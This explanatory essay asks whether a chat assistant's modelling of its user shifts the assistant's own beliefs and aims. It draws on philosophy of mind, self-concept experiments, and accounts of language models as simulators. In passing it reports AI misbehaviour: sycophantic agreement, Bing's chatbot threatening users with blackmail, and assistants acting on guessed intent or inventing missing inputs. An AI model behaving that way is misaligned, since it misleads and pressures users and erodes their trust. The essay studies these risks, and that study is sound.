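# Does simulating the user change an AI assistant's own goals and dispositions?

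## Two accounts of mind reading, and how a chat model handles two speakers

Psychologists and philosophers use the terms mind reading, theory of mind and mentalizing for working out what another agent believes, wants, feels or intends. People do this constantly and mostly without noticing. For example, someone who watches a housemate set off for the corner shop may conclude that she wants bananas and thinks the shop has some. Two accounts of how people do this have dominated the debate since the 1980s. According to theory-theory, they apply a largely tacit body of knowledge about how minds work. According to simulation theory, they mainly reuse their own mental processes to recreate the other person's states and observe the result.

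The dispute now bears on chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. Each runs on a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, which has to infer a good deal about the user to answer well. It may do this by applying knowledge about people, or by something closer to simulation, in which part of the network temporarily works through the user's beliefs or aims as if they were its own. If it simulates, one might worry that some of those beliefs or aims persist, so that an assistant modelling a conspiracy theorist or a fraudster becomes slightly more like one. Whether this worry is sound depends on easily confused details of the theories of human mind reading, and on how chat models work.

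### One prediction, made both ways

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes a friend who wants sushi and believes he can order some by calling a restaurant, Yama Sushi. On either theory, a competent mind reader will predict that he calls.

On the theory-theory account, she relies on a law that she probably couldn't put into words, which philosophers call the law of the practical syllogism. According to this law, if someone wants an outcome and believes that a certain action will achieve it, then, other things being equal, he will decide to take that action. She infers her prediction by applying the law with sushi as the outcome and the phone call as the action. A predictor doesn't need to be able to want sushi, or anything else, to make this inference.

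On the simulation account, she imagines wanting sushi and believing that a call will get it. She feeds these pretend states into the decision-making system she uses to choose her own dinners. The system runs "off-line", meaning that its output does not lead to action, and it produces a pretend decision to call. She attributes that decision to her friend. She can run her own decision-making system instead of consulting a law about desires and decisions.

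Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, philosophers who criticize simulation theory, explain it with a comparison to engineering. To predict how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather, an engineer can calculate from its specifications and aerodynamic theory, or she can build a model and try it out. A person simulating someone else doesn't have to build a model, because her own mind serves as one. This was also the original argument for simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed in 1986. They asked, in effect, why anyone would store a general theory of systems like herself when she already has such a system. Alvin Goldman took up the idea in 1989 and gave it its fullest statement in his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*.

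The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes how theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from and what form it takes. Alison Gopnik and her collaborators think that children build their theory of mind much as scientists build theories, by collecting evidence and revising hypotheses, and that they usually grasp the idea of a false belief at around age four. Peter Carruthers and others locate the knowledge in a largely innate module specialised for attributing mental states. On the strictest versions of that view, the module has no access to the person's other beliefs. Heidi Maibom and Peter Godfrey-Smith replace the list of laws with adjustable models of how beliefs, desires and actions are related.

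The model-based version of theory-theory is rather close to simulation theory. Its defenders can agree that a person predicts her friend by running a model, but they need not accept that she is reusing her own decision-making system.

### What counts as a simulation

Since both routes can end in the same answer, a correct prediction does not reveal which one someone took. The difference lies in how the answer came about, and simulation theorists have put some effort into pinning that down. The working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines a requirement of resemblance with one of reuse. Call the friend's state M and the predictor's state M*. Slightly condensed, M* is a mental simulation of M if and only if:

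1. M and M* are both mental states.
2. M* resembles M in some significant respects.
3. One cognitive process generates M, and another generates M*.
4. The process behind M uses a cognitive mechanism of a certain type, and the process behind M* reuses a mechanism of that same type.

The first clause excludes a weather model, however closely it resembles a storm, because neither is a state of mind. The resemblance in the second clause can be in content, in the role the state plays in thinking, in how it feels, or in its basis in the brain. In the third clause, a process is a piece of information processing, such as seeing or visualising, considered apart from the hardware. A mechanism is the physical structure that carries it out. Someone *uses* a mechanism when it performs its primary function and *reuses* it when it performs another. In the sushi case, M is the friend's decision, M* is the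 pretend decision, and the mechanism is whatever people use to make decisions.

Resemblance without reuse is not enough for simulation. Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana and someone elsewhere pictures one. The two states resemble each other, but nobody would call Lisa's seeing a simulation of the other person's daydream. Goldman addressed this by requiring that the simulating state have the function of resembling the other. Susan Hurley, another simulation theorist, objected that this requirement still admits states produced by theorizing. Imagine that Rosanna, an extraordinarily powerful reasoner, produces a perfect mental picture of the banana by calculating from detailed knowledge of how vision works. Her picture meets Goldman's requirement, but she arrived at it exactly as theory-theorists describe, so only the reuse requirement keeps it from counting as simulation.

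Reuse without resemblance is not enough for simulation either. While Lisa looks at her banana, someone else may reuse his visual system to picture the Golden Gate Bridge. As Goldman pointed out, it would be bizarre to say that he is simulating Lisa.

Heal objects to the whole approach. Suppose the mind had two decision-making mechanisms that followed the same logical principles, one for real beliefs and desires and the other for imagined ones. An imagined decision would then involve no reuse, but it might still seem to simulate the real one. She concludes that a definition should not specify mechanisms. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft reply that one mechanism takes fewer resources than two, and that people's imagined decisions plainly draw on their real beliefs, which would be odd if separate systems handled them. The disagreement has practical importance because a duplicate mechanism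 would be much easier to isolate than a shared one.

A mental state can also meet the definition without helping anyone read a mind. Napoleon picturing a red apple in 1815 simulates the experience of anyone who sees a red apple today. Simulation theory therefore has to claim both that such states exist and that they play a large part in how people understand each other. There is decent evidence for the first claim. Visualising recruits some of the brain areas involved in sight, and patients who fail to notice the left half of what they see also leave out the left half of what they imagine. Some simulation seems to be automatic. Wicker and colleagues found in 2003 that the same region, the left anterior insula, responded preferentially when people smelled something foul and when they watched disgusted faces. The second claim is harder to establish, since a brain response that accompanies understanding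 might equally result from it.

### Goldman's three stages and Gordon's recentring

Goldman and Gordon are both simulation theorists, but they disagree about what happens between pretending and understanding.

In Goldman's version, the predictor first simulates her friend's situation, which produces a pretend decision to call the restaurant. She then introspects, noticing the state she is in and classifying it as a decision. Finally, she attributes the decision to her friend, judging that he or she will decide to call. Strictly speaking, only this last judgement is mind reading, and the earlier stages cause it. The pretend decision remains the predictor's own throughout, but it is labelled as standing for someone else's.

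Gordon thinks the introspection and the inference from self to other are unnecessary. His predictor recentres on her friend, as an actor does on a part, so that "I" refers to the friend within the pretence. She does this instead of asking what *she* would do in his situation. Once she has made that shift, she represents him as being in a certain state of mind without any further judgement. She can report his beliefs by considering the world from his point of view. To find out whether he believes that the restaurant is open, she asks, within the pretence, whether it is open.

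Goldman and other critics of Gordon answer that catching a flash of disgust from John's face is different from judging that John feels disgust, so it cannot amount to mind reading on its own. Gordon replies that most everyday understanding of others does not take the form of judgements. Carruthers objects to Goldman's account that if reading others depends on introspection, there should be people with intact introspection who cannot read others, and Carruthers finds no such cases.

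In his later work *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon moves further from the picture of two minds with a border between them. He supposes that people have a single action-planning system, which runs forwards to plan their own actions and in reverse to find the goals that would explain someone else's. For example, a woman sees a walker heading for a puddle and expects him to step aside. She could in principle wipe her own beliefs and desires from the system before working out why he did so, but that would throw away good information, since he too probably sees the puddle and dislikes wet feet. She could also change nothing, but then she would never understand anyone who differed from her. Gordon proposes that the system keeps the existing inputs and changes them only where predictions fail, much as video compression stores only what differs from one frame to the next.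 A few things, such as one's own pain, do not carry over at all.

Gordon calls this agent-neutral coding. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) stresses that the predictor does not export her own belief to the walker. The puddle in the path is at first a fact that belongs to nobody in particular, and the system separates "mine" from "his" only when there is a reason to. If that is right, a leak between minds would look different. Goldman's simulator confuses herself with the other person when she loses track of whose mental state is whose, whereas Gordon's may do so because she never made the distinction.

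### The collapse argument and the hybrids

Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulation is really a kind of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on what he knows about physics. He asked why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different, since in both cases knowledge of the thing imitated seems to drive the imitation.

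Heal and Goldman answered that people are very like each other, so a person who imitates another person can run the same kind of process that the other is running. She needs a theory to imitate a bridge because she has no bridge-like process to run. Frank Jackson replied that she must then assume that the other person is like her, and that this assumption is a bit of theory. The best response is that the two people must be alike, but nobody has to know that they are, just as salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure whether or not anyone knows chemistry.

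The reply is a fair answer to Jackson, but it implies that simulation is only as reliable as the likeness between the two parties, and that the simulator needs information where they differ.

Most researchers therefore now accept hybrid accounts, which combine simulation with theory. Heal's version divides the work by subject matter. Simulation covers rational steps from one contentful state to another, such as a friend's step from wanting sushi to calling the restaurant. If the friend has taken an unfamiliar drug, pretending will not reveal its effects, so the predictor has to know something about the drug. Other hybrids rely mainly on tacit theory and give simulation a supporting role. A single prediction can also draw on both, as when someone uses general knowledge to choose which pretend beliefs to start from.

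Patients with Huntington's disease who have trouble feeling disgust also have trouble recognising it in faces, as simulation theorists would expect, yet they can still attribute disgust from other visual cues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence does not yet settle how much each process contributes.

### Quarantine, and two ways for it to fail

Suppose the predictor hates raw fish. To predict her friend's choice correctly, she has to keep her own distaste out of the pretence. If she then pretends to decide on sushi, that pretend decision should not lead her to order it herself. Quarantine means keeping one's own states out of a simulation and keeping simulated states out of one's own beliefs and decisions.

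When a mind reader's own states get into her simulation, she makes an egocentric error by attributing them to the other person. Such errors are the classic evidence for simulation theory. In a well-known test, children watch a puppet called Maxi put chocolate in a cupboard and leave. His mother then moves it to the fridge. Asked where Maxi will look, children under four typically point to the fridge, where they know the chocolate is. Adults make this kind of error too. Keysar and colleagues had participants hide an object in a bag without the experimenter's knowledge, then follow the experimenter's instructions to move objects around a grid. Participants often reached for the hidden object when the description happened to fit it, although the experimenter could not have meant it.

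Simulation theorists explain these errors by saying that predictors start with their own beliefs and that setting them aside takes effort. But De Vignemont and Mercier (2013), in *Under influence*, doubt that such errors can decide between the theories. Keysar's participants may have matched a description to an object without considering anyone's mind. And a theory-theorist can say that people use the rule of thumb "others are like me", which is usually right but sometimes wrong.

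A more basic difficulty is that the worry about chat assistants concerns altercentric error, in which the user's state changes the assistant's own judgement or action. In an egocentric error, the assistant would instead attribute its own knowledge or opinions to the user, and so misread the user. Even if egocentric errors are common, that does not show that altercentric ones occur.

Egocentric and altercentric errors also arise at different points in simulation. De Vignemont and Mercier break simulation into four steps: choosing the inputs, running the process off-line, getting an output, and attributing it. Egocentric errors enter with the inputs. Altercentric errors come later, after the predictor has read the other person correctly, and they can happen in two ways. She may lose track of whose belief she is simulating and take it for her own, as someone in an anxious crowd becomes anxious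 without noticing whose anxiety it was. Or she may know that the belief isn't hers, but it guides her behaviour anyway. The nearest everyday comparison is a soldier who acts on his officer's judgement while privately disagreeing, although he does so more or less voluntarily.

So simulation leaves room for altercentric error, but the evidence that it happens is thin. Kovács and colleagues showed people a cartoon smurf, a ball and a screen. When the smurf expected the ball to be behind the screen, viewers who did not expect it there detected it as quickly as those who did. Samson and colleagues asked people to count discs on the walls of a virtual room. People were slower and made more mistakes when a figure in the room could see a different number of discs. But in the experiment where participants never had to take the figure's point of view, the extra mistakes disappeared and the remaining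 delay was small.

Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025), in *Testing “quarantined” metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, looked for errors in where people thought an object was, instead of delays. They reasoned that representing another person's belief *as* a belief ("she thinks the ball is on the left") should not affect where someone searches, because it is a thought about her, whereas simulating her belief might, because it is a thought about the ball. They buried a ping-pong ball in a metre-long trough of sand and then moved it, either in front of a second person or while she was out of the room. The participant, who had seen everything, marked where he thought the ball was.

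In two experiments with 34 participants each, the marks fell about a centimetre nearer to the old spot when the second person wrongly believed the ball was still there. In the first experiment, this shift did not appear when participants had just answered a question about the second person's left and right, which was meant to strengthen it. A third experiment, with 64 participants, hid the ball's new position so that knowing it could not mask the effect. The shift did not appear there either, and marks fell on average 31.4 centimetres from the old spot when the second person believed the ball was there and 28.3 centimetres from it when she had no such belief.

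Samuel and colleagues conclude that their results fit separate representation better than simulation. That seems right, though a simulator that reliably quarantined the other person's states from its own would produce the same null result. Even the earlier, positive results would not have settled the matter, because merely predicting the other person's reach might have influenced a participant's own hand movement.

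De Vignemont and Mercier raise an evolutionary problem for the simulation account. If that account is right, people's frequent egocentric errors suggest that quarantine often fails, so altercentric errors should be frequent too. But natural selection should have worked against creatures that easily absorbed the false beliefs of others. Either people have further defences against absorbing them, or simulation plays a smaller part in mind reading than its defenders think. Experiments on people who deliberately imagine being someone else also bear on this question.

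### How a chat model handles two speakers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In the first and largest phase of training, developers adjust the network's weights, typically billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They do this by minimising the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over a very large body of text.

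That text has many authors and includes novels, forum quarrels, interviews and court transcripts. In a court transcript, the next line may be the lawyer's or the witness's, and the same weights have to predict both. Developers do not build a separate network for each speaker or set aside part of the network for the model's own voice. At this stage the model has almost no voice of its own, so if it is given the opening of a rant, it will continue the rant.

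To turn such a model into a chat assistant, developers put the user's and the assistant's messages in a single document, with special markers to show where each turn begins and ends. The model writes the text that follows the marker for the assistant's turn. When it produces the end marker, the software stops it and waits for the user's next message. The markers serve some of the same functions as the labels in Goldman's account.

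In post-training, developers then train the model further on example conversations and reward it for answers that score well with human raters, other models or automatic checks. This produces the assistant persona, the character the model speaks as by default, with a fairly stable manner and characteristic opinions and refusals. When training on example conversations, developers commonly count only the model's errors in predicting the assistant's turns. Post-training therefore mostly shapes how the network writes as the assistant, while its ability to predict other speakers comes largely from the earlier phase.

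As the network processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A component called attention lets the computation at a later token use activations from earlier ones, which is how a user's message affects the reply. The user model is whatever the network represents about the person it is talking to, such as that she is a beginner or distrusts doctors, and during a conversation it has to be in the activations. The weights normally stay fixed while people chat, so any change the user causes in the assistant comes through the text and the activations it produces. A new conversation starts without that change unless the software carries over notes or earlier messages.

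Researchers have two basic tools for examining activations. The first is a probe, a simple classifier or direction that reads a property from them. To build one, researchers might collect activations from conversations with users who do and do not hold some belief, then look for weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b separates the two groups, where h is the list of activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, since a classifier can pick up a pattern that doesn't affect the reply.

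Steering tests whether a model uses the information represented by a direction in its activations. Researchers add a direction v to the activations, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change, or they remove the direction, and then see how the output changes. If adding a supposed "the user is a beginner" direction makes the explanations simpler, that is evidence that the direction affects the reply. The evidence is not conclusive, because a direction may mix several properties and a strong change can disturb much else in the model.

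### What carry-over would be

Carry-over is a change in the assistant's own beliefs, manner or aims that happens because it represents the user's. The assistant's own beliefs are what it asserts and relies on, and its own aims are what it pursues, when it speaks as the assistant rather than reporting someone's view or playing a part. Neither "belief" nor "aim" implies experience here.

A case counts only if it meets three conditions. First, the network represents some state of the user. Second, the assistant's own state moves towards that state, compared with what the same model would have said or done with a different user. Third, the representation causes the shift, so if researchers could change the represented state while keeping the conversation's wording and everything else the same, the assistant's state would change accordingly.

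Suppose a user mentions in passing that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the assistant infers that she will look for the parliament in Sydney, it has read her mind correctly. If it then tells her that the capital is Canberra, quarantine has held. If it writes that the capital is Sydney, carry-over is one possible cause. Alternatively, post-training may have taught the model to go along with users, or the appearance of "Sydney" in the text may have made the model more likely to repeat the word. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or siding with the user beyond what the evidence supports, is a pattern of behaviour that could have any of these causes.

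An assistant may write tersely to a terse user because short answers suit her, without any change in its own character. It may also help with her plan because she asked, without adopting her goal. It adopts the goal only if it pursues it as its own and continues to do so when she no longer asks.

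## Evidence that people become more like those they imagine

The sandbox experiments tested whether people absorb someone else's false belief when nobody has asked them to consider what that person thinks. Psychologists get a more dependable effect when they ask people to imagine someone else. Afterwards, people describe themselves as slightly more like that person.

### Rating oneself, a friend, and oneself again

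*Simulating Other People Changes the Self* (Meyer, Zhao and Tamir, 2019) reports eight online studies. In one, 185 people recalled 42 events from their own lives, such as receiving good news, and marked on a slider how good or bad they had felt. Each participant then named a friend they thought similar to themselves, and judged how that friend would feel in 14 of the events and how the average American would feel in another 14. They imagined nobody in the rest. Finally, they rated all 42 of their own memories again. The slider showed no numbers, so they could not simply repeat their earlier answers.

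Let s₁ and s₂ be a participant's first and second ratings of her own memory, and t her rating for the other person. The shift towards the other person is |s₁ − t| − |s₂ − t|, averaged over events. If she rates her own good news at 70, her friend's at 80 and then her own at 73, the gap falls from 10 to 7, so the shift for that event is 3.

The average gap fell from 17.12 points to 15.66. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.21. That is large by the usual conventions, but in this design it depends more on how consistently people moved than on how far. They moved 2 points towards the friend and 0.9 towards the average American. Ratings of events for which participants had imagined nobody changed about as much as ratings of events for which they had imagined the average American. Imagining the average American therefore seems to have affected the direction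 of the change but not its size.

Meyer and colleagues then varied the task:

- 180 people rated personality traits, and moved 1.9 points towards a friend and 1.1 towards the news anchor Walter Cronkite.
- 401 people imagined two acquaintances unlike themselves, and moved 1.7 points towards the one they liked and 0.9 towards the one they disliked.
- 177 people wrote paragraphs instead of using a slider. The similarity between their descriptions of themselves and of others, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.16 to 0.18.
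- 201 people rated physical traits such as "clean" and "symmetrical", and moved 2.2 points towards a friend and 0.9 towards the Empire State Building.

The last result is hard to explain by simulation, since a building has no mind to simulate. Meyer and colleagues suggest that their procedure kept participants thinking about themselves while they judged the building. They may be right, but then comparing oneself with something would be enough to produce a shift, without any mind reading.

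Meyer and colleagues also tested whether people had simply drifted towards the last number they had given. They had 168 participants read about a stranger and judge the stranger's feelings in 14 of 28 events. For the other 14, the screen showed an answer presented as the stranger's own, and participants clicked on it. The gap, initially 10.46, fell to 8.91 where participants had made the judgement themselves and rose to 11.53 where they had copied it. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the shift requires simulation.

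This comparison is weaker than it looks because of how the researchers invented the stranger's answers. They placed each one a certain distance above or below the participant's own first rating, choosing the direction at random. Suppose a participant first gives 60, and the stranger's answer is 50 or 70. If she later gives 75 for no particular reason, the gap becomes 25 or 5, which averages 15, up from the original 10. If she gives 65, the gap becomes 15 or 5, and the average stays at 10. Because random variation can widen the average gap but not narrow it, the gap would tend to rise even if the copied answers had no effect. That rise could hide a modest pull towards them.

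The experiment also leaves open a simpler explanation. While judging how a friend would react to a piece of news, a participant may change her mind about how good such news is for anyone. She would then rate both the friend and herself by her new opinion, and the two ratings would converge even though she had adopted nothing from the friend.

### How long the shift lasts and how far it spreads

In *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge*, Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir (2021) repeated the memory experiment and added longer delays. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

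| Delay before second self-rating | Source | Participants | Gap before | Gap after | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Meyer and colleagues | 185 | 17.12 | 15.66 | 0.21 |
| None | Rubin-McGregor and colleagues | 184 | 12.65 | 10.93 | 0.28 |
| 24 hours | Meyer and colleagues | 136 | 13.71 | 12.99 | 0.04 |
| 24 hours | Rubin-McGregor and colleagues | 152 | 13.24 | 12.59 | 0.06 |
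| 48 hours | Rubin-McGregor and colleagues | 373 | 12.79 | 12.49 | 0.01 |

After two days the shift was 0.3 points, which was just statistically significant for both targets together (p = 0.038) but not for the friend or the average American alone. Meyer and colleagues also ran a second 24-hour study, with 256 people, and report another shift towards the target. But the averages they print, 11.63 before and 12.27 after, would be a shift away from it, so they have probably swapped the two figures.

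The delayed effects are small, but they count against one rival explanation. People's moods and their use of the slider may drift during a session, which could make the later ratings resemble each other. With a day's delay, though, the first self-ratings and the ratings of the friend come from the same session, so such drift should work against the effect.

Rubin-McGregor and colleagues also found that the shift spreads to related traits. When 185 people rated themselves on one word, such as "kind", and a friend on a synonym, such as "compassionate", their self-ratings shifted as far towards the friend as when the words were identical. The same held for 172 bilingual people who rated themselves in one language and the friend in the other. In another study, rating a friend on an unrelated physical trait, such as "clean-shaven", produced no shift. The shift therefore seems to involve the idea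 of the trait, not just the word. None of these trait studies included a delay.

The basic shift has replicated well, but the finding that people shift more towards those similar to them has not. Meyer and colleagues found this difference in their early studies, but not in their 24-hour or writing studies. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues found almost identical shifts towards the friend and the average American. They suggest that their participants, most of whom lived outside the United States, may have felt closer to the average American than Americans do. This is unlikely, because participants in their no-delay study rated their similarity to the average American at 34 out of 100, compared with 50 in the matching study by Meyer and colleagues.

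Schneider, Rubin-McGregor and colleagues (2024) found the larger effect again in two of the four studies in *Simulation Requires Activation of Self-Knowledge to Change Self-Concept*. They argue that people change only to the extent that they draw on self-knowledge while imagining the other person. As evidence, they report that older adults, who are less likely to do this, changed less. But older adults differ from younger ones in many other ways, and may have more settled views of themselves. Diana Tamir is an author of all three papers, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

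### Readers who take on a character

All the results so far concern how people rate or describe themselves. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues say the effect on lasting attitudes and behaviour has not yet been tested.

The evidence on behaviour comes from studies of people reading fiction. In *Changing Beliefs and Behavior Through Experience-Taking* (2012), Kaufman and Libby studied "experience-taking", their term for when a reader spontaneously assumes a character's identity and experiences the character's thoughts and goals as if they were her own. In three of their six studies, readers who were less focused on themselves did more of this, and afterwards described their own introversion or extroversion as more like the character's. One of these three studies had only 38 participants.

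In another study, Kaufman and Libby had students read a story about a student who votes on Election Day. They varied whether the character narrated the story and whether the character attended the reader's own university. According to the science news site Medical Xpress (2012), 65% of those who read a first-person story about a student at their own university later said they had voted, compared with 29% of those who read a first-person story about a student at a different university.

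That is a far bigger effect than two points on a slider, but the evidence for it is the students' own reports of having voted. It could also occur without simulation, because a student who reads that someone at her university votes may conclude that students like her vote, and do the same.

The last two studies measured attitudes. In one, heterosexual readers read about a gay character, and in the other, white readers read about a Black character. Readers who learned the character's sexuality or race late in the story did more experience-taking, stereotyped the character less and viewed his group more favourably than those who learned it early. However, readers can think better of a group without adopting a character's beliefs or aims.

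Kaufman and Libby found more change when readers were thinking less about themselves, whereas Schneider and colleagues found more when people drew on self-knowledge. Both findings could be right if they involve different processes. Using oneself as a guide to judge how a friend would feel resembles simulation as Goldman describes it. Experience-taking is closer to Gordon's recentring, in which "I" comes to refer to the other person.

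*Effect of perspective taking on the cognitive representation of persons* (Davis, Conklin and colleagues, 1996) also describes a merging of self and other, but in the opposite direction. People who took a stranger's role became more likely to attribute their own traits to the stranger, especially flattering ones. This does not show that they changed. The overlap shrank when they also had to do a distracting memory task. If the overlap had come from failing to set their own traits aside, which takes effort, distraction should have increased it. They were probably using themselves as a model for the stranger, and the memory task left them less able to do so.

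### An altered memory or a failed quarantine

Meyer and colleagues explain their results by noting that memories are easier to alter when someone has just retrieved them. Suppose a woman imagines how her friend Claire would take a romantic rejection. She recalls how embarrassed she was by her own rejection and also considers that Claire is thick-skinned. Her memory then changes slightly, so that she remembers taking the rejection a little more as Claire would. Something similar happens when a witness hears a false detail about a crime and later remembers having seen it.

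On the memory account, she may know throughout which reaction is hers and which is Claire's, but the record of herself that she used to imagine Claire's reaction changes. This differs from a failed quarantine, in which she would mistake Claire's imagined reaction for her own, or act on it while knowing it was Claire's.

The two accounts also differ in how long the effect should last. Confusion over whose state is whose should clear up soon after the simulation ends, whereas an altered memory should persist. The measured effect fits neither account well, since most of it disappears within a day but some remains after two days. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues note that ordinary false memories can last for months or years, and suggest that memories of oneself may need repeated reinforcement before they change permanently. Researchers have run comparable before-and-after tests on language models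 in long conversations, where the memory account is harder to apply because the model's weights stay fixed.

Priming is another possible explanation. Having just thought about a thick-skinned friend, the woman may still have toughness on her mind when she describes herself. Priming would also explain the spread to synonyms, though probably not an effect a day later. Participants may also guess that the experimenters expect a change and adjust their answers to match. To do this convincingly, they would have to remember roughly how they had rated the other person on each event, which is harder after a delay.

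### Whether simulation theory allows altercentric error

Clear evidence that people absorb the states of those they imagine would not necessarily favour simulation theory. De Vignemont and Mercier point out that, at first sight, altercentric errors, in which other people's states intrude on one's own judgements, count against Goldman's version of it. Goldman holds that people understand others by way of their own minds, so one would expect their own states to distort their picture of others, and not the reverse. If errors run both ways, people seem to understand themselves and others in similar ways. This fits the view of theory-theorists such as Carruthers, who thinks that people interpret their own beliefs and other people's with the same faculty.

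A simulation theorist could reply that altercentric errors happen only when people theorize. Goldman's hybrid account allows this reply, but De Vignemont and Mercier find it hard to reconcile with his emphasis on the first person. They prefer to argue that simulation is prone to such errors, because the simulator has the pretend belief herself and only a label marks it as someone else's.

Samuel and colleagues recount a similar argument that Vittorio Gallese and Goldman made in 1998. When someone watches another person act, the same muscles in her own body become more ready to move. Gallese and Goldman took this as a sign that she is recreating the other person's plan and has not fully suppressed it.

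The reply makes altercentric errors compatible with simulation theory, but it makes the theory harder to test because the frequency of these errors would depend on how well quarantine works.

Samuel and colleagues also describe two findings that are more favourable to simulation than their own. Lurz and colleagues found in 2022 that chimpanzees searching for food were biased towards the place where another individual wrongly believed it to be, but not when that individual knew the true location. Erle and Topolinski found in 2017 that people who took someone else's visual perspective made numerical guesses, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, that were closer to that person's. This result comes closest to absorbing an opinion, but Samuel and colleagues note that people can make a guess without being committed to its truth. Someone who has no idea how tall the tower is has little reason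 to stick to their own figure.

In most experiments on altercentric error, the other person is not trying to tell the participant anything. De Vignemont and Mercier stress that people treat communication differently, considering whether the speaker is honest and competent and tending to reject what conflicts with their existing beliefs. But a direct statement is less ambiguous than a glance and commits the speaker to its truth, so it is more likely to change a listener's mind. So experiments with silent onlookers are a poor guide to how far people absorb the views of someone talking to them, which is closer to a chat assistant's situation.

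## The case that the assistant partly becomes its user

People shift slightly towards others when they set out to imagine them. A language model spends most of its training on a related task, predicting what other people will write. Some writers on AI conclude that an assistant cannot keep itself wholly separate from its user. Their argument has four steps:

1. One network, with one set of weights, predicts both the user's words and the assistant's.
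2. What people write depends on what they believe, want and feel, so a network that predicts a person well will tend to recreate those states.
3. Nothing in the network's design separates one speaker's states from another's. The network has to learn the separation from text, and it learns it imperfectly.
4. A state that the network recreates for the user can therefore affect what it writes as the assistant, as if the state were the assistant's own.

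The first step is a fact about how developers build chat models. The second and third are empirical claims. Even if both are true, the conclusion is only that carry-over can happen, which leaves open how often it does and how much it matters.

### From simulators to a bleeding mind

The idea that predicting something leads to recreating it owes much to *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. AI safety researchers had mostly expected to deal with agents, systems that pursue their own goals. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, did not fit that description. It could write as a smuggler planning a route across guarded borders, and just as readily as someone with the opposite aims. Janus proposed calling the network a simulator and its characters simulacra, and compared them to the laws of physics and the things that obey them. The laws of physics govern every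 movement of a student's pen during an exam, but a failing grade reflects the student's knowledge. On this view, a character's beliefs and aims likewise belong to the character and not to the network. The same network can also produce several characters at once, such as the people in a scene of a story.

On this view the assistant is one simulacrum and the predicted user is another. But janus uses "simulator" in a different sense from Goldman. In Goldman's account, a person predicts her friend's choices by using the system that makes her own. Janus's network has no choices of its own to begin with. In janus's account, it learns something like the physics of text, a set of rules for how any situation develops. Applying general rules to everybody is closer to the model-based version of theory-theory than to simulation theory, so calling a language model a simulator doesn't settle how it works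 out what people are thinking.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds use janus's idea to describe chatbots without treating them as people. They compare a chatbot to an improvising actor. Developers give it a short description of the assistant's character. The conversation then adds to or overrides that description, so a user can "deliberately or unwittingly" draw the chatbot into a quite different role. In February 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users with blackmail and told others that it loved them.

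Shanahan and colleagues think the model never settles on one character. In a game of Twenty Questions, the model does not choose an object at the start. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. They think of the assistant's character similarly, as a range of characters that fit the conversation so far.

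If Shanahan and colleagues are right, a user can change the assistant a great deal by making some characters more plausible than others, which doesn't require the network to recreate her state of mind. Someone who writes as if she were in a spy thriller may get an assistant that talks like a spymaster rather than a copy of herself. They were also writing mainly about models before post-training, which now does much more to fix the assistant's character. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, proposed a successor to this account, the persona selection model. They still describe the assistant as roughly like a character in a story that the model generates, and leave open whether anything besides that character has aims.

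In *The Bleeding Mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez (2025) largely accepts the simulator view but argues that the simulated characters leak into one another. Lopez offers arguments about training but no experiments.

### Alice, Bob and the missing eggs

In Lopez's first example, Alice says she is going to bake a cake and skips off to the kitchen. Bob suddenly feels guilty about the omelette he had that morning. Alice opens the fridge.

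Most readers expect Alice to find no eggs. In real life, what she says next would depend on what she expected and what she saw, not on Bob's guilt. In a story, his guilt is the best clue available, because writers leave out irrelevant details. If they mention an omelette, eggs probably matter. A model trained on such text can predict Alice's dismay directly from Bob's thought, without tracking what either of them believes or what is in the fridge. Lopez infers that models learn to let one character's private thoughts shape another's words, and that they will do this even where they shouldn't. Lopez concedes that a model may eventually learn to keep the two separate, but argues that such shortcuts make this harder.

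One commenter objected that anyone who could read Bob's mind would be right to treat his guilt as evidence about the eggs. This seems correct. Bob's thought affects the prediction of Alice's words, but only through what it implies about the fridge's contents. Alice would be absorbing his state of mind only if, for example, she complained about the omelette before opening the fridge.

Lopez then considers a model that learns only from transcripts in which a human assistant succeeds in helping a boss, without mistakes or false starts. Suppose that "clean up this table" means "sort the rows" to six bosses in ten and "delete the duplicates" to the other four. Real assistants sometimes guess wrong and sometimes ask, but the training data excludes those transcripts, so the assistant in it always does what the boss had in mind. The model then doesn't need to represent what the boss wants separately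 from what the assistant thinks the boss wants, because the two never differ.

If a real user is unlike the people giving instructions in the training transcripts, the model misjudges what she wants, and the assistant acts on that mistake without hesitation. It may assume her web project uses React, a popular programming library, when she never said so. It may also invent things the task requires but she hasn't provided, because nothing was ever missing in its training.

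Another commenter asked how anything could leak here, since an assistant is supposed to see the whole conversation. Lopez replied that the problem is the shared representation. The network should store the user's intent separately from the assistant's estimate of it, so that the assistant can allow for the estimate being wrong. When the two are stored together, Lopez suggests, it is as if the assistant could feel the user's intent directly.

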